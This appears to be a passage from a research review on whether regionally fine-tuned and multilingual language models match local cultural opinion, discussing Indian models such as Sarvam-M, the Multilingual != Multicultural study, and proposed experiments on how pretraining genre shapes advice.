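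The comparison is not quite a before-and-after test, because the researchers used the parent model's finished chatbot, while developers often build such models from its pretrained version. Some of each difference may therefore come from the two companies' post-training rather than from Indian text.

On 94 survey questions where Indian and American opinion diverge, the researchers measured which public a model resembled:

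lean = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

A score of +1 means fully Indian and −1 fully American. No model leaned significantly toward India when asked in English, and Sarvam-M scored about −0.22. In one example, 53% of Indian respondents called military rule a good way to govern, while Sarvam-M gave a 98% probability to "very bad". A developer might be content with that answer, so a lean toward American opinion is not always a defect, though the failures on etiquette are harder to defend.

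Agarwal and colleagues also asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on a favourite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking a boss for leave. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed. For food and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions, such as pizza and Oprah Winfrey, were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue. Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made every first suggestion Indian, but the prose still read like a brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

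The researchers blame a shortage of Indian text, especially in pretraining. They did not test this, but the models' technical reports make it plausible. The developers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra machine-translated English instructions into Hindi or other Indian languages. One of the native-language sources was a set of about 6,000 Hindi wikiHow articles, and the how-to genre may already be too common. Krutrim-2 fits the explanation less well, because an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, yet it still leaned toward American opinion.

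*Fluent but Foreign* shows that regional fine-tuning did not recover cultural alignment in six models with 24 billion parameters or fewer, several of them trained on translated text. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites it as demonstrating that regional fine-tuning cannot do so, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. A larger model trained on letters, local newspapers and recorded conversations could do better.

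Collecting such text raises the question of consent, which Indigenous communities have pressed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local universities and civil-society groups maintain small collections of examples and norms, while the communities decide what the collections include and who may use them.

### Whether better language skills bring better cultural fit

In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether models absorb a society's values along with its language. If they did, developers could wait for multilingual models to improve. The study covered English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, using three Gemma models and three from OpenAI, the latest being GPT-4o. The researchers had each model imagine polling a handful of people on a topic such as abortion, then compared the share of imagined respondents in favour with the share in real surveys.

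The study found a mixed relationship between language ability and cultural alignment, although Sahu and colleagues cite it as finding no correlation. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local opinion more closely in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held only in English. There was no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models matched local opinion less closely. With three models in each family, a single unusual one could produce or hide a trend.

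A model's consistency across runs predicted its match with the surveys better than its language skills did. A model whose simulated public is mostly favourable on one run and hostile on the next can't reliably resemble any country. Some of what looks like cultural bias in small models may therefore be noise, which general improvements could reduce.

The study also offers evidence on whether an American lean comes from pretraining or post-training. Rystrøm and colleagues reasoned that models writing in Danish or Dutch, each spoken mainly in one country, should express local values if pretraining text determines those values, and American ones if mostly English post-training does. When writing in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American than to Dutch opinion. Three of the six leaned the same way in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. No single cause easily explains this pattern.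 The countries in the study have fairly similar values, so the test would miss problems that appear only between cultures that differ more.

### Testing the corrections on advice

Researchers have tested few of these corrections on anything like a request for advice. The PRISM questions and the Indian writing tasks come closest, because the models had to produce free text and people from the cultures took part. But in a typical PRISM message, a British user says they hated the vote for Brexit and asks what the chatbot thinks. Answering that well requires tact and some knowledge of Britain, but not the kind of judgment needed to advise a daughter on whether to tell her parents about a job abroad before or after she accepts it.

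All of these projects also treat the imbalance as cultural. None changed the mix of genres in pretraining and then tested the models' advice. Myntti and colleagues varied the genre but did not test advice. Their small models and text sorted by genre could be an inexpensive starting point for a study that does both.

A developer could also run the experiment with markers. Sahu and colleagues' markers record subject and task but not genre, so the developer would have to label each pretraining document as a how-to guide, a story, a sermon or an interview. The developer could then train one model on all of them and ask it the same question about the brother's shop under each label. If the model advised firm boundaries under the "how-to" label, but patience and a visit to an aunt under the "story" label, that would be direct evidence that genre affects its advice. People from several societies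 could then judge which answers they would follow.
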